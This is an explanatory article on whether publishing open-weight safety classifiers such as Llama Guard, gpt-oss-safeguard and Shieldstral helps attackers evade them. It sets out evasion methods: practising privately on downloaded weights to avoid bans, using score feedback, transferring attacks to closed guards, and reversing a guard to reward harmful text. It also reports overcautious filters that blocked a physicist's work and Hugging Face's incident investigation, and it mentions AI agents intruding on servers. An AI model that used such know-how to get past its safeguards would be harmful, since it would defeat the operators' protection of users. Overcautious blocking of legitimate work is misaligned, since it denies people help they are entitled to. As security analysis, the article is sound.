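# Open-weight safety classifiers: does publishing guard models help attackers evade them?

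## What a guard model is and what its publication reveals

A guard model, also called a safety classifier or guardrail model, is a classifier that judges whether text breaks a safety policy. Companies that run AI services use guard models to check what goes into and comes out of the main model, the general-purpose system that writes the answers. The service can then stop a dangerous request or answer even when the main model would have let it through.

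Several developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Mistral AI, publish the weights of guard models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model in private. Other guards stay closed, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic run in front of their strongest systems. Publishing a guard gives developers without a safety team a working filter and researchers something to inspect, but it also gives attackers a copy to practise on. How much that copy helps an attacker depends on how guards work and on what the developer has released.

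A guard can screen the prompts sent to the main model, the answers it produces, or both. According to *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta's documentation for its 12-billion-parameter guard, screening prompts catches unsafe material before the main model does any work. Screening answers gives the main model a chance to handle a bad prompt well, so the user loses an answer only when the answer itself is bad. In some of Meta's internal tests, screening prompts reduced violations more than screening answers did, but it also produced more refusals. Some guards screen an answer while the main model is still generating it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one that judges each token (a word or fragment of a word) as it appears. Other safeguards use no separate model and instead read danger signals from inside the main model. *PGuard* (2026), a paper on one of these,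 calls them native guardrails and calls separate guard models external. A developer can publish an external guard without publishing the main model.

A guard model takes in a prompt, a prompt with its answer, or a whole conversation, and some guards also accept images. The outputs vary more. Some guards return only a label, "safe" or "unsafe", perhaps with the category of harm. Others return a number, and a few write out their reasoning before they give a verdict.

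### From a score to a decision

Shieldstral, a guard model that Mistral AI released in August 2026, is a useful example because its score is simple to calculate. The operator asks the model a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), defines the score as the probability the model gives to "yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Suppose the model gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The score is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. The operator blocks every text that scores above a chosen threshold. Mistral's default of 0.5 would block this text, but an operator could let it through by raising the threshold to 0.7, without changing the model.

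Choosing a threshold means trading missed harm against false positives, which are harmless texts that the guard blocks. The figures below are invented, for a service that screens 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, but the same pattern holds for any imperfect guard.

| Threshold | Harmful answers blocked | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92 | 8 | 990 |
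| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 297 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 45 | 50 |

The strictest setting misses only eight harmful answers, but it raises nearly eleven false alarms for every correct block. Real guards face the same trade-off, often with worse results. Meta reports that in an in-house test on English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would miss 31 harmful answers among the same 10,000 and block 1,089 harmless ones. This is a rough guide at best, because Meta's test gave equal weight to thirteen kinds of harm that would not be equally common in real traffic.

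Users notice the false positives. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the example of the closed filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that the system sent eight to nine percent of tasks to a weaker model, and a medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work so often includes the word "nuclear".

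No single setting is right everywhere, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team dealt with this by giving Qwen3Guard a third label, "controversial", which the operator treats as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The team scored both modes by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of blocks that were justified. On ToxicChat, a public set of English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter guard scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On another set, Aegis, strict mode did better, scoring 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode. The team also found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the guard more permissive, so that it reclassified some borderline texts as safe. An operator can therefore change what the guard blocks by adjusting the threshold or retraining the guard,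 and an outsider may not see either change directly.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta's first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, set the pattern for guards with a built-in list of harms. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and answers labelled by Meta's red team (staff who attack a system to find its flaws). The list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category. Software can use the probability of that first word as a score.

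Even this early guard's categories were not entirely fixed, because the list sat in the text that the model received with each request, and an operator could replace it. To train the model to follow the list, Inan and colleagues removed violated categories from some training examples and changed the label to "safe". They reported that the model also worked with entirely new policies without further training. Still, Meta tuned the model to its own six categories, and its successor Llama Guard 4 to fourteen, thirteen of them based on a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. Categories trained into a model suit some services badly. Mistral's researchers point out that text that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool could do harm on a mental-health platform.

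In October 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each model takes two inputs, a policy written by the operator and the content to judge under it. The model reasons through the policy in writing, then gives its verdict. An older classifier infers the policy from what its labelled training examples have in common. Because gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy directly, the operator can rewrite it and run the new version the same day.

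OpenAI made the pair by further training gpt-oss, its open-weight general models. The larger has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor; the smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Both read only text. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises operators to write a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few borderline examples. The models can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but in early testing 400 to 600 worked best. The operator also chooses how long the model should reason and what form the verdict takes, from a bare 0 or 1 to a record of the broken rule and a rationale. Mozilla.ai's developer page *gpt oss safeguard* leaves the score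 field empty for these models because they produce a verdict and no calibrated probability. Operators therefore have no dependable score on which to set a threshold, and have to edit the policy to make the guard stricter or more lenient.

OpenAI states two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still judge content more accurately than gpt-oss-safeguard does from a policy alone, and OpenAI suggests that building one may be worth the time for complex risks. Second, the gpt-oss-safeguard models are slow and expensive to run, so it is hard to use them on all of a platform's content. In its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower check, and sometimes runs that check in parallel so that the user doesn't have to wait for it to get an answer.

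The accuracy figures partly support the first limitation. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6% on an internal test with several policies at once. The test counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so the scores are weak evidence of how either model would do with one clear rule. But OpenAI does report that each policy added to a single request slightly reduces accuracy.

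Shieldstral also reads its policy at run time but skips the written reasoning. Each request contains an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a single yes/no question, and the text or image to judge. The model computes one word of output, which the software turns into the score described above. This is why a model with 3 billion parameters can do the job on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. However, each question covers only one policy. For a combined verdict, Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* tells operators to list the categories in the instruction and ask one broad question, such as whether the content is unsafe.

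The hard part was teaching a small model to answer the specific question it was given rather than flag anything that looked harmful. Mistral's researchers assembled about 54.1 million training examples. Many use the same harmful text twice, once with a question about the harm it contains, where the right answer is "yes", and once with a question about a related harm, where the right answer is "no". For example, the right answer is "no" when the text is a threat of arson and the question is about kidnapping. On a validation set with fine-grained categories, the base model without safety training never flagged anything. Training on public data alone raised F1 to 61.1, and adding examples written for this purpose by another language model raised it to 84.4.

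A guard that follows a written policy also inherits the gaps in that policy. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another such guard, states that the model may label a risk safe when the active policy does not cover it. An operator who downloads this kind of guard has to write the policy, and much of the protection depends on it.

### The main guards in late 2026

| Guard | Developer | Date | Size (parameters) | Licence or access | Policy |
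|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12 billion | Open weights, Llama 4 Community License | 14 categories |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba (Qwen Team) | 2025 | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | 9 categories, strict or loose |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | 21 and 117 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Operator writes it |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | August 2026 | 3 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Operator writes it |
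| Moderation API models | OpenAI | In service by 2023 | Not published | Closed, outsiders can query it | Fixed categories |
| Safety Reasoner | OpenAI | In service by October 2025 | Not published | Closed, internal | OpenAI's own |
| Constitutional classifiers | Anthropic | 2025 | Not published | Closed, part of Anthropic's services | Anthropic's own |

Researchers still test against several other open-weight guards, including WildGuard, PolyGuard and Google's ShieldGemma. The licences of "open" models also differ. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, alter and resell the model. Under Meta's licence, companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to apply for permission, and anyone downloading the model has to enter a full legal name, a date of birth and an employer. The form is little obstacle to an attacker, who could enter a false name.

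### Three levels of access

Outsiders can have one of three levels of access to a guard. With decision-only access, they see only whether the service allowed or blocked a text, so they cannot distinguish a text that scored 0.51 from one that scored 0.99. Often they also cannot tell whether the guard was responsible, since the main model may have refused on its own. Each attempt also passes through the operator's servers, so the operator can log and count the attempts and close the account.

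With score access, an outsider also sees the guard's numerical score for each text. They can compare two blocked texts and see which came closer to passing, so they learn more from a failed attempt than they would from the verdict alone. Closed guards sometimes provide scores too. Inan and colleagues, who used moderation services for comparison, noted that most of the services developers can query return a probability for each category of harm. But the queries still go through the provider, who can watch for someone revising texts to get closer to the threshold for passing.

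Anyone with a guard model's weights can run it as often as their hardware allows, read every score, and trace inside the model how a given text produces its result. Shieldstral runs on one ordinary graphics card, and gpt-oss-safeguard also lets users read its reasoning about why a text broke the policy. Nobody else sees this testing, and for a defender that may matter as much as the detail an attacker gains, because an operator cannot ban an account that never used the service.

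An outsider can learn more from the weights of some guards than from others. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on categories listed in its documentation, so a downloaded copy comes close to the whole guard. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard come without the operator's policy, and the same copy will pass or block the same text depending on the question it receives. An outsider has to guess that question, but the guess may not need to be exact. Mistral's researchers varied the wording of questions in training so that Shieldstral would behave consistently when operators phrase a policy differently. If that worked, an outsider who guesses the topic and the strictness should get verdicts close to the real ones, and hiding the precise wording would protect little. This is an inference from the training method and would need to be tested.

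### What a release contains and what stays private

Developers can publish more than a guard model's weights. Meta released code with the first Llama Guard. The Qwen Team published its category definitions and a test set. OpenAI released a set of policies on risks to teenagers that gpt-oss-safeguard can use directly. Mistral published working code for the score, including the default threshold of 0.5, and a detailed account of the training data. About 45.2 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training examples come from open-source text datasets, so a competent outsider could assemble a similar dataset without Mistral's copy. An attacker might therefore have a usable stand-in (a model to practise on in place of the real target) even if the developer doesn't publish its weights.

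An operator who adopts a published guard can still keep its threshold private, along with its policy if the guard takes one as input. *PGuard*'s developers set their threshold on held-out data, and an operator can set its own using its own traffic without disclosing it. Operators can also train the guard further, which both Apache 2.0 and Meta's licence allow, so that the deployed model differs from the public one. This can be a small change. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a guard for AI agents whose users add a category of risk by training a small extra component without changing the main weights. The same components also work when attached to Meta's Llama Guard 3, so a company could run a well-known public guard with private attachments. The operator may also have other safeguards that an outsider knows nothing about, such as the main model's own training, a second classifier,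 or staff who review flagged accounts.

Operators can keep their choice of guard secret, although some licences make this harder. Meta's requires anyone who offers a product or service containing its Llama models to display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface or document. An attacker who sees this learns which family of models to download, but not whether the service uses Llama to answer users or as a guard. Apache 2.0 has no such requirement for someone who only runs a service.

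### Two acts of publishing

Arguments about open guards often conflate publishing a guard model for others to use with publishing the guard that protects the developer's own service. In the first case, an attacker gets a model related to the target and must rely on transfer, meaning that an evasion prepared on one model also works on another. In the second, the attacker has the target itself, or at least the part of it contained in the weights.

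Meta says that its Llama Moderations API, which screens text and images for developers, incorporates Llama Guard 4, a model anyone can download after filling in a form. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of an approach it developed internally, but it has kept Safety Reasoner, the tool that screens its own products, private. OpenAI's documents don't always distinguish clearly between the two. The user guide calls Safety Reasoner the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard and at one point describes OpenAI as evaluating content with gpt-oss-safeguard itself. Their similarity matters for estimating how well attacks developed on gpt-oss-safeguard would transfer to Safety Reasoner, but OpenAI has not published Safety Reasoner's weights for comparison.

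A small company that downloads a guard model and runs it unchanged has published nothing, yet an attacker who learns which guard it uses has the filter's weights. Meta or Mistral decided to publish the model, but the risk falls on whoever deploys it with the default policy and a threshold of 0.5.

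## The case against publishing guard models

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, objected to gpt-oss-safeguard the week after OpenAI released it. "Making these models open-source can help attackers as well as defenders," he told Fortune, and he expected the release to "make it easier to develop approaches to bypassing the classifiers and other similar safeguards." His remarks appear in Nolan's *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (2025). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI system to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. Krueger's warning about "other similar safeguards" also covers unpublished guards, because an attacker who learns to get past gpt-oss-safeguard may also learn something about similar closed models.

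Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute share this worry. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers protect their systems by "tightly controlling access to safeguard components". They advise against exposing these components or their "close siblings" through open-weight releases or moderation services that outsiders can query. The researchers had broken a set of defences they built themselves, in one test by developing the attack on a different system.

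Their advice is limited to preventing catastrophic misuse of proprietary AI, meaning mass casualties or large-scale economic damage. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a shorter account by the same team, recommends that developers keep their production filters strictly separate from publicly available models. A developer could follow that rule and still publish a guard for others, as long as it did not closely resemble the one the developer uses in production. The team also released its own test defences for other researchers to build on. The case against publishing is therefore strongest for a guard that protects a dangerous system, and weaker for models that are less like that guard.

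### Private practice

Getting past a filter usually takes many attempts, and with a closed guard any of them may attract the operator's attention. Suppose, for illustration, that each suspicious query has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The share of accounts still open after *n* queries is then 0.99ⁿ, so half are banned within 69 queries and only about 0.7% last through 500. An attacker who makes 500 attempts on a downloaded copy runs no risk of a ban.

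The operator also loses the record of those attempts. Failed queries show what people are trying to do and roughly how close they are getting, so an operator who sees them in time can fix the guard before anyone succeeds. If attackers practice on their own copy of the guard, the operator may not learn of an evasion until it works on the deployed system.

The attacker still risks being caught, because they eventually have to send the finished evasion to the real service. McKenzie and colleagues point out that monitoring is less likely to catch an attack prepared on a stand-in, since theirs needed only 40 queries to the target. If each query carried a 1% chance of a ban, about 67% of accounts would still be active after 40 queries.

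The operator cannot see or punish what happens on someone else's computer, but how much protection it loses depends on numbers that the example assumes. If the chance of a ban were 0.1% per query, about 61% of accounts would survive 500 queries, so closed access would provide much less protection. Attackers can also open new accounts. At 1% per query, someone who replaces each banned account loses five, on average, over 500 queries. Replacing them is easy if an account needs only an email address, but hard if it needs identity documents. The example may also understate the protection from closed access, because it treats each query as an independent risk, whereas a real operator might grow more suspicious as the attempts add up.

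The comparison also leaves out the other open models that an attacker could download. If a developer keeps its guard closed, the attacker can still practise privately on one of these, but it will be less like the target. The value of secrecy depends on how much worse that practice is.

### Better feedback

An attacker learns very little from a guard that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" and blocks nearly everything, because a block is the expected result. If the guard stops 99 of every 100 attempts, each verdict carries on average about 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. An attacker with the weights can instead calculate how a change in the text would affect the score.

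The private copy and the finer feedback are more useful together. Nolan describes attackers using other software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts until some work. At a 1% chance of a ban per query, no account would last through a search that large, but on the attacker's own hardware the search takes only computing time. Nolan also warns that when a guard reads a written policy, attackers who have the weights can more easily write prompts that trick it into ignoring that policy.

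Weight access by definition reveals more than the other levels do, but few studies have directly compared whether the extra information leads to more successful evasions of guard models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on large language models in general, reports that attacks using a model's weights can outperform the best attacks made without them. It makes a more cautious claim about guardrails, citing "some evidence" that access to a model's guardrails can raise the success rate.

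According to the same review, attacks without weight access already succeed often in many cases. Where that is true, publishing the guard may save the attacker time and money without changing the outcome much. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that determined attackers were likely to succeed anyway. But defenders are still worse off when an attack takes less time and money, because more people can carry it out.

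Closed services can also leak feedback that helps attackers. McKenzie and colleagues observe that some services tell users which safeguard blocked a request, or let them infer it, so an attacker can work on one safeguard at a time. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running each request through every stage, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage did. A developer who withholds the weights but doesn't follow this advice still gives attackers some of this feedback.

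### One evasion, many targets

An attacker who finds a way to evade a popular open guard can reuse it against every service that runs that guard. Prompt Guard, a small classifier that Meta released in 2024, gives some idea of the possible scale. It looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or other material that an AI system reads. The download counter on Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* showed 897,744 downloads in the month to early June 2026. The number of services running it must be far lower, since one company's software can download the same file many times and many of the users will be researchers, but clearly more than a few companies use it.

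If two services run the same guard with the same settings, a text that passes one will almost certainly pass the other, because the guard performs the same calculation on the same input. This may not hold once an operator changes the settings or trains the guard further, as Meta recommends for Prompt Guard. Public information doesn't show how often operators make such changes. Prompt Guard's page links to only five versions that others have trained further, but a company that customises its filter has no reason to publish the result.

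The argument that publishing a guard helps attackers evade related guards depends on how often evasions transfer. Krueger, who warns about "similar safeguards", and McKenzie and colleagues, who warn about "close siblings", assume that this happens often enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Nolan reports that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on proprietary ones, which could mean one attempt in three or one in a thousand. The rate probably depends on how much the two guards have in common. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that developers make their production guards different from anything an attacker could download, either by training them on private data or by building them from an unreleased base model.

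This advice is hard to apply to OpenAI's release because outsiders can't measure how closely gpt-oss-safeguard resembles the private Safety Reasoner. Vasilios Mavroudis, a principal research scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, told Nolan that OpenAI probably considers the risk to its main models low because it has other safeguards, including staff who continually test its defences. That may be right, but it is a guess about OpenAI's reasoning, not a measurement of the risk. It also does little to reassure a small company that has downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard and has no such staff.

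### No recall

An operator who finds a serious flaw in a closed guard can replace it for every user at once. A developer who has published the weights can release a better version and ask people to switch, but cannot delete the copies they have already downloaded. Zingg and colleagues add that language models have no established update channel like the ones that deliver software patches. Someone running a model offline may never hear of the new version, and someone who has modified the model may find that an update is incompatible. Lightweight repairs are unreliable, and retraining a large model is expensive. Partly for these reasons, they conclude that for language models "the scale tips in favor of the adversary".

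Their conclusion doesn't fully apply to guards. Zingg and colleagues discuss general-purpose models, and an attacker can keep running a flawed one to get harmful answers. An attacker can only use an old guard for practice, which is useful only while somebody still runs that guard or a close relative. An operator who replaces a flawed guard therefore gains protection, much as a company does when it patches its software. Retraining may also be easier for guards, since Meta says Prompt Guard is small enough to train further without specialised hardware.

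The greater danger is that operators will not switch. Meta tells developers to migrate to Llama Prompt Guard 2, yet the download figure above is for the original. Some of those downloads surely come from researchers who want the old version for comparison, and others may come from software set up long ago and forgotten. But if even a small share come from live services, a flaw found in the original will stay useful to attackers after Meta has fixed it in the successor. Nobody can recall the weights, and download counts are poor evidence of how long operators keep using a guard with known flaws.

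### False confidence

Nolan reports that some safety experts, whom she doesn't name on this point, fear that gpt-oss-safeguard will give companies a false sense of security. A company installs a guard from a well-known developer, sees good test results and assumes it has dealt with the problem, while attackers study the same guard for as long as they like.

Meta reports that Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in a dataset it had not seen in training and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. The implied miss rate of one jailbreak in forty applies, at best, to attackers whose prompts resemble those in the test. An attacker who keeps revising a prompt on a private copy of the model until it passes could succeed far more often. Meta itself warns that because the model is open, attackers may construct attacks designed to mislead it. The company still considers the guard worth deploying,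 partly because an attack then has to get past both the guard and the main model, and it advises operators to add other protections.

So the information was available to anyone who read the documentation. Whether operators read it, and whether they trust an open guard too much, are questions about behaviour, and Nolan's article offers expert opinion on them rather than a survey or field study. A company that buys access to a secret filter may be just as overconfident, so the objection counts against publication only if openness makes the overconfidence worse or its consequences more serious.

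### Turning a guard round to seek harm

Another objection, separate from evasion, is that someone could in principle use a guard model to produce harmful content, by rewarding a second system for everything the guard model flags. The best-known precedent comes from drug discovery. In an experiment that Urbina and colleagues published in 2022, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took software that penalised toxicity when designing molecules and made it reward toxicity instead. The software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, including a nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody physically made any of them. The researchers recommended that developers keep more control over how people use such models by offering them through a public interface and providing code and data on request.

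OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes something similar happening with text, by accident. Researchers were training a language model with a learned reward, a score based on human ratings, when a programming error reversed its sign. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only that kind of text. A second reversed sign kept the text fluent. The reward model was not a guard, but the accident shows that a reversed score can steer a text generator towards what the score was meant to discourage.

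There seems to be no published case of an attacker using a guard model to judge whether attacks on an AI system have worked, though an attacker would be unlikely to publish one. The closest example on record is defensive. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Llama Guard among the models that could judge whether an automated tester had drawn an unsafe answer from an AI system, so that developers can find and fix the weakness.

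A reversed guard may also be less useful to a malicious user than a reversed toxicity predictor. The predictor estimated a property that a poison needs, while a guard estimates whether a text breaks a policy, which weapon instructions can do without being correct. Someone who optimised text to trigger the guard might get instructions that look dangerous but don't work, and would still need a generator with the relevant knowledge. Reversing a guard is possible in principle, but it is an open question whether doing so would give a malicious user anything beyond what the generator already provides.

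## The case for publishing guard models

Robert Trager favors publishing because he expects determined attackers to get past safeguards anyway. He told Nolan that he and his colleagues had recently found, without looking for one, a method that beat every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time, but he gave no details of the test behind that figure. If closed guards can't stop determined attackers, publishing a guard gives up little protection against them and provides other developers with a filter that works on "the less-determined folks". This argument assumes that publication doesn't make evasion easy enough for the less determined as well.

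The publishers talk more about rights and access. OpenAI prepared gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that promotes open safety software. In ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, says that safety tools "should be available for all to study, modify and reuse". ROOST adds that nobody can withdraw the model. That permanence protects small platforms, though opponents of publication consider it a danger. A company that rents a closed filter can lose it when the provider retires it or raises the price, while a downloaded guard keeps working.

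Meta's reasons were more practical. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), which introduced the first Llama Guard, set out to "level the playing field" for developers and to standardise safety tools. By then people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 100 million times. Anyone who runs one of those models on their own machine gets no filter from Meta's servers, so a downloadable guard is the obvious choice. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that the operator should write the policy because products differ too much for any single list of harms to be correct. This is a better argument for flexible guards than for open ones, since a closed service could also accept a written policy.

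All of these organisations have something to gain. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST, which has $27 million. ROOST's support for OpenAI's release is therefore not an independent endorsement. Nolan points out that OpenAI is competing for business customers with Anthropic, whose reputation for strong guardrails helps it sell Claude. These interests don't make the organisations' reasons wrong.

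### Protection that small operators can run themselves

Training a conventional guard takes thousands of labelled examples. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that gpt-oss-safeguard would probably help small enterprises that couldn't train such a model on their own.

Anyone who uses a published guard still has to pay to run it. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. Smaller guards cost much less. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes a 440-megabyte guard that runs on an ordinary Android phone's processor. It starts to answer within 2.5 seconds and matches or beats a version about seven times its size on Meta's safety tests.

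A guard that runs on a phone or a company's own server can screen text without sending it to anyone else. That matters to a hospital screening messages about patients, or a firm screening personnel files. Companies want the same privacy from other security tools. Marchandon reported in September 2026, in *Belgium's Aikido launches cybersecurity AI model as demand for local tools grows*, that the Belgian firm Aikido had released an open-weight model so that companies could avoid sending sensitive code to outside providers. But local screening only keeps text private if the main model is local too. A clinic that screens prompts on its own server and then passes them to a commercial chatbot still sends the chatbot's provider every prompt that the guard doesn't block.

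Small operators can also get protection from closed services. OpenAI offers its classifier for child-abuse images free, but only to verified organisations and through its own servers, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. The stronger reason for publishing weights is that operators keep control of the guard and the text it processes.

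The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed in July 2026 to share open security tools, uses an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to illustrate the value of control. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate using Claude models, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and contained the intrusion.

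The false positive came at a very bad time for Hugging Face, which could do nothing to correct it. But the incident is a more direct argument for open main models than for open guards. Even if Anthropic had published its classifiers, Hugging Face couldn't have switched off the copies running in front of Claude.

### Local rules and borrowed values

An operator who runs a guard can decide what it should block. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews, which a standard list of harms would not cover. With the weights, an operator can also train the guard on text in its users' language or combine it with other detectors. Meta built LlamaFirewall, a free tool that coordinates several guards, partly for this purpose. Meta's Chennabasappa describes it in Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* as a platform for "community-built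 plugins, rules, and detectors".

There is some evidence that adaptation works. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes adding a simple statistical model to an existing guard to estimate whether each verdict is correct under the operator's policy. In tests of three open guards on two datasets, the method moved the guards' verdicts closer to the policy in all six combinations. Both datasets contained only single exchanges in English, so the result is weak evidence about other languages or long conversations.

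John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worries about operators who use guard models without adapting them. In remarks that Nolan repeats, he argued that any safety standard reflects the values and priorities of the organisation that wrote it. If the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standard, he said, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety", and people may stop asking what different sectors need. Closed guards also reflect their makers' values, but a good free guard can spread much further. Meta has said it wants to standardise safety tools, which comes close to what Thickstun fears.

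ROOST answers that organisations "don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules and standards", because gpt-oss-safeguard reads whatever policy it receives. But they do have to write their own, and OpenAI admits in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI offers its teen-safety policies, which cover six kinds of risk, as a starting point that operators can edit and translate. An operator who uses them unchanged adopts OpenAI's view of safety, though OpenAI took advice from outside groups such as Common Sense Media.

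ROOST's answer also depends on the guard following the policy. Researchers have only begun to test this, and *SafePyramid* (2026) judges that earlier work falls short of a systematic evaluation. In *LPG* (2026), researchers took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard for written policies, did so in only 36%. It labelled most texts safe when given no policy, so the policy did affect its verdicts, but when given one it often flagged texts that the remaining rules allowed.

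A possible explanation is that safety training gives a guard strong assumptions about what is unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes this hypothesis in terms of probability, in which the guard starts with a prior belief about whether a text is unsafe and the policy is evidence that can shift it. Suppose training has left the guard with odds of 99 to 1 that a text is unsafe, and a permissive policy is 10-to-1 evidence that the text is safe. The odds fall to 9.9 to 1, so the guard is still 91% confident that the text is unsafe. If it had started at 3 to 1, the same policy would have lowered its confidence to 23%. The researchers predict that guards would follow policies better if they sorted texts into neutral categories, such as 1 and 2, instead of "safe" and "unsafe".

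*Shieldstral* reports a better result, an F1 of 91.3 for Mistral's guard on a test with 90 fixed questions. Like the guard's training data, the test pairs many harmful texts with questions about a different harm, so a guard that flags everything alarming would do badly. Mistral designed the test itself, but the result suggests that a guard can learn to follow the operator's question. Neither this result nor DynaGuard's shows how far gpt-oss-safeguard lets operators depart from OpenAI's view of safety. For now, Thickstun's objection is strongest against guards with built-in categories and against operators who never change the defaults.

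### Outside scrutiny

A researcher who has a guard model's weights can check whether the model flags harmless posts about one religion more often than harmless posts about another. The researcher could try the same test through a closed service, but sending it thousands of borderline texts looks much like an attack and might get the account closed. The provider may also forbid the work. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage research into their vulnerabilities.

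Published weights also make experiments repeatable. Two teams can run the same test on the same weights years apart, whereas the provider of a closed guard may have changed it in between. Inan and colleagues released the first Llama Guard partly so that other researchers could develop it further.

Mavroudis told Nolan that sharing how defences work may cause "some kind of short-term pain" but over the long term produces defences that are hard to get around. Software security has worked this way for decades, with outsiders finding flaws and developers fixing them, so that the next version is harder to break. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness helps only if people actually study the code and developers promptly fix the flaws that are found.

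Guards may be harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software bug without affecting anything else, but a guard's flaw may be a tendency to misclassify a whole family of texts. Retraining the guard to classify those texts correctly can change how it classifies others, as happened when the Qwen Team added safe examples to its training data, so a repair doesn't necessarily leave a guard with fewer flaws. The long-term benefit Mavroudis forecasts depends on developers repairing guards faster than attackers find new ways past them.

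The guard that outsiders study may also differ from the one a company uses. ROOST presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a model "currently used in some of the most consequential products", but OpenAI says it uses Safety Reasoner, which is private. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two on one public test set. But two guards that each miss 10% of harmful texts may miss different ones, so someone who finds a flaw in gpt-oss-safeguard can't assume that Safety Reasoner shares it.

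### Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of open security tools often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One, as Hall and colleagues paraphrase it, is that a system should not depend on staying secret, so that its theft by an enemy does no harm. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

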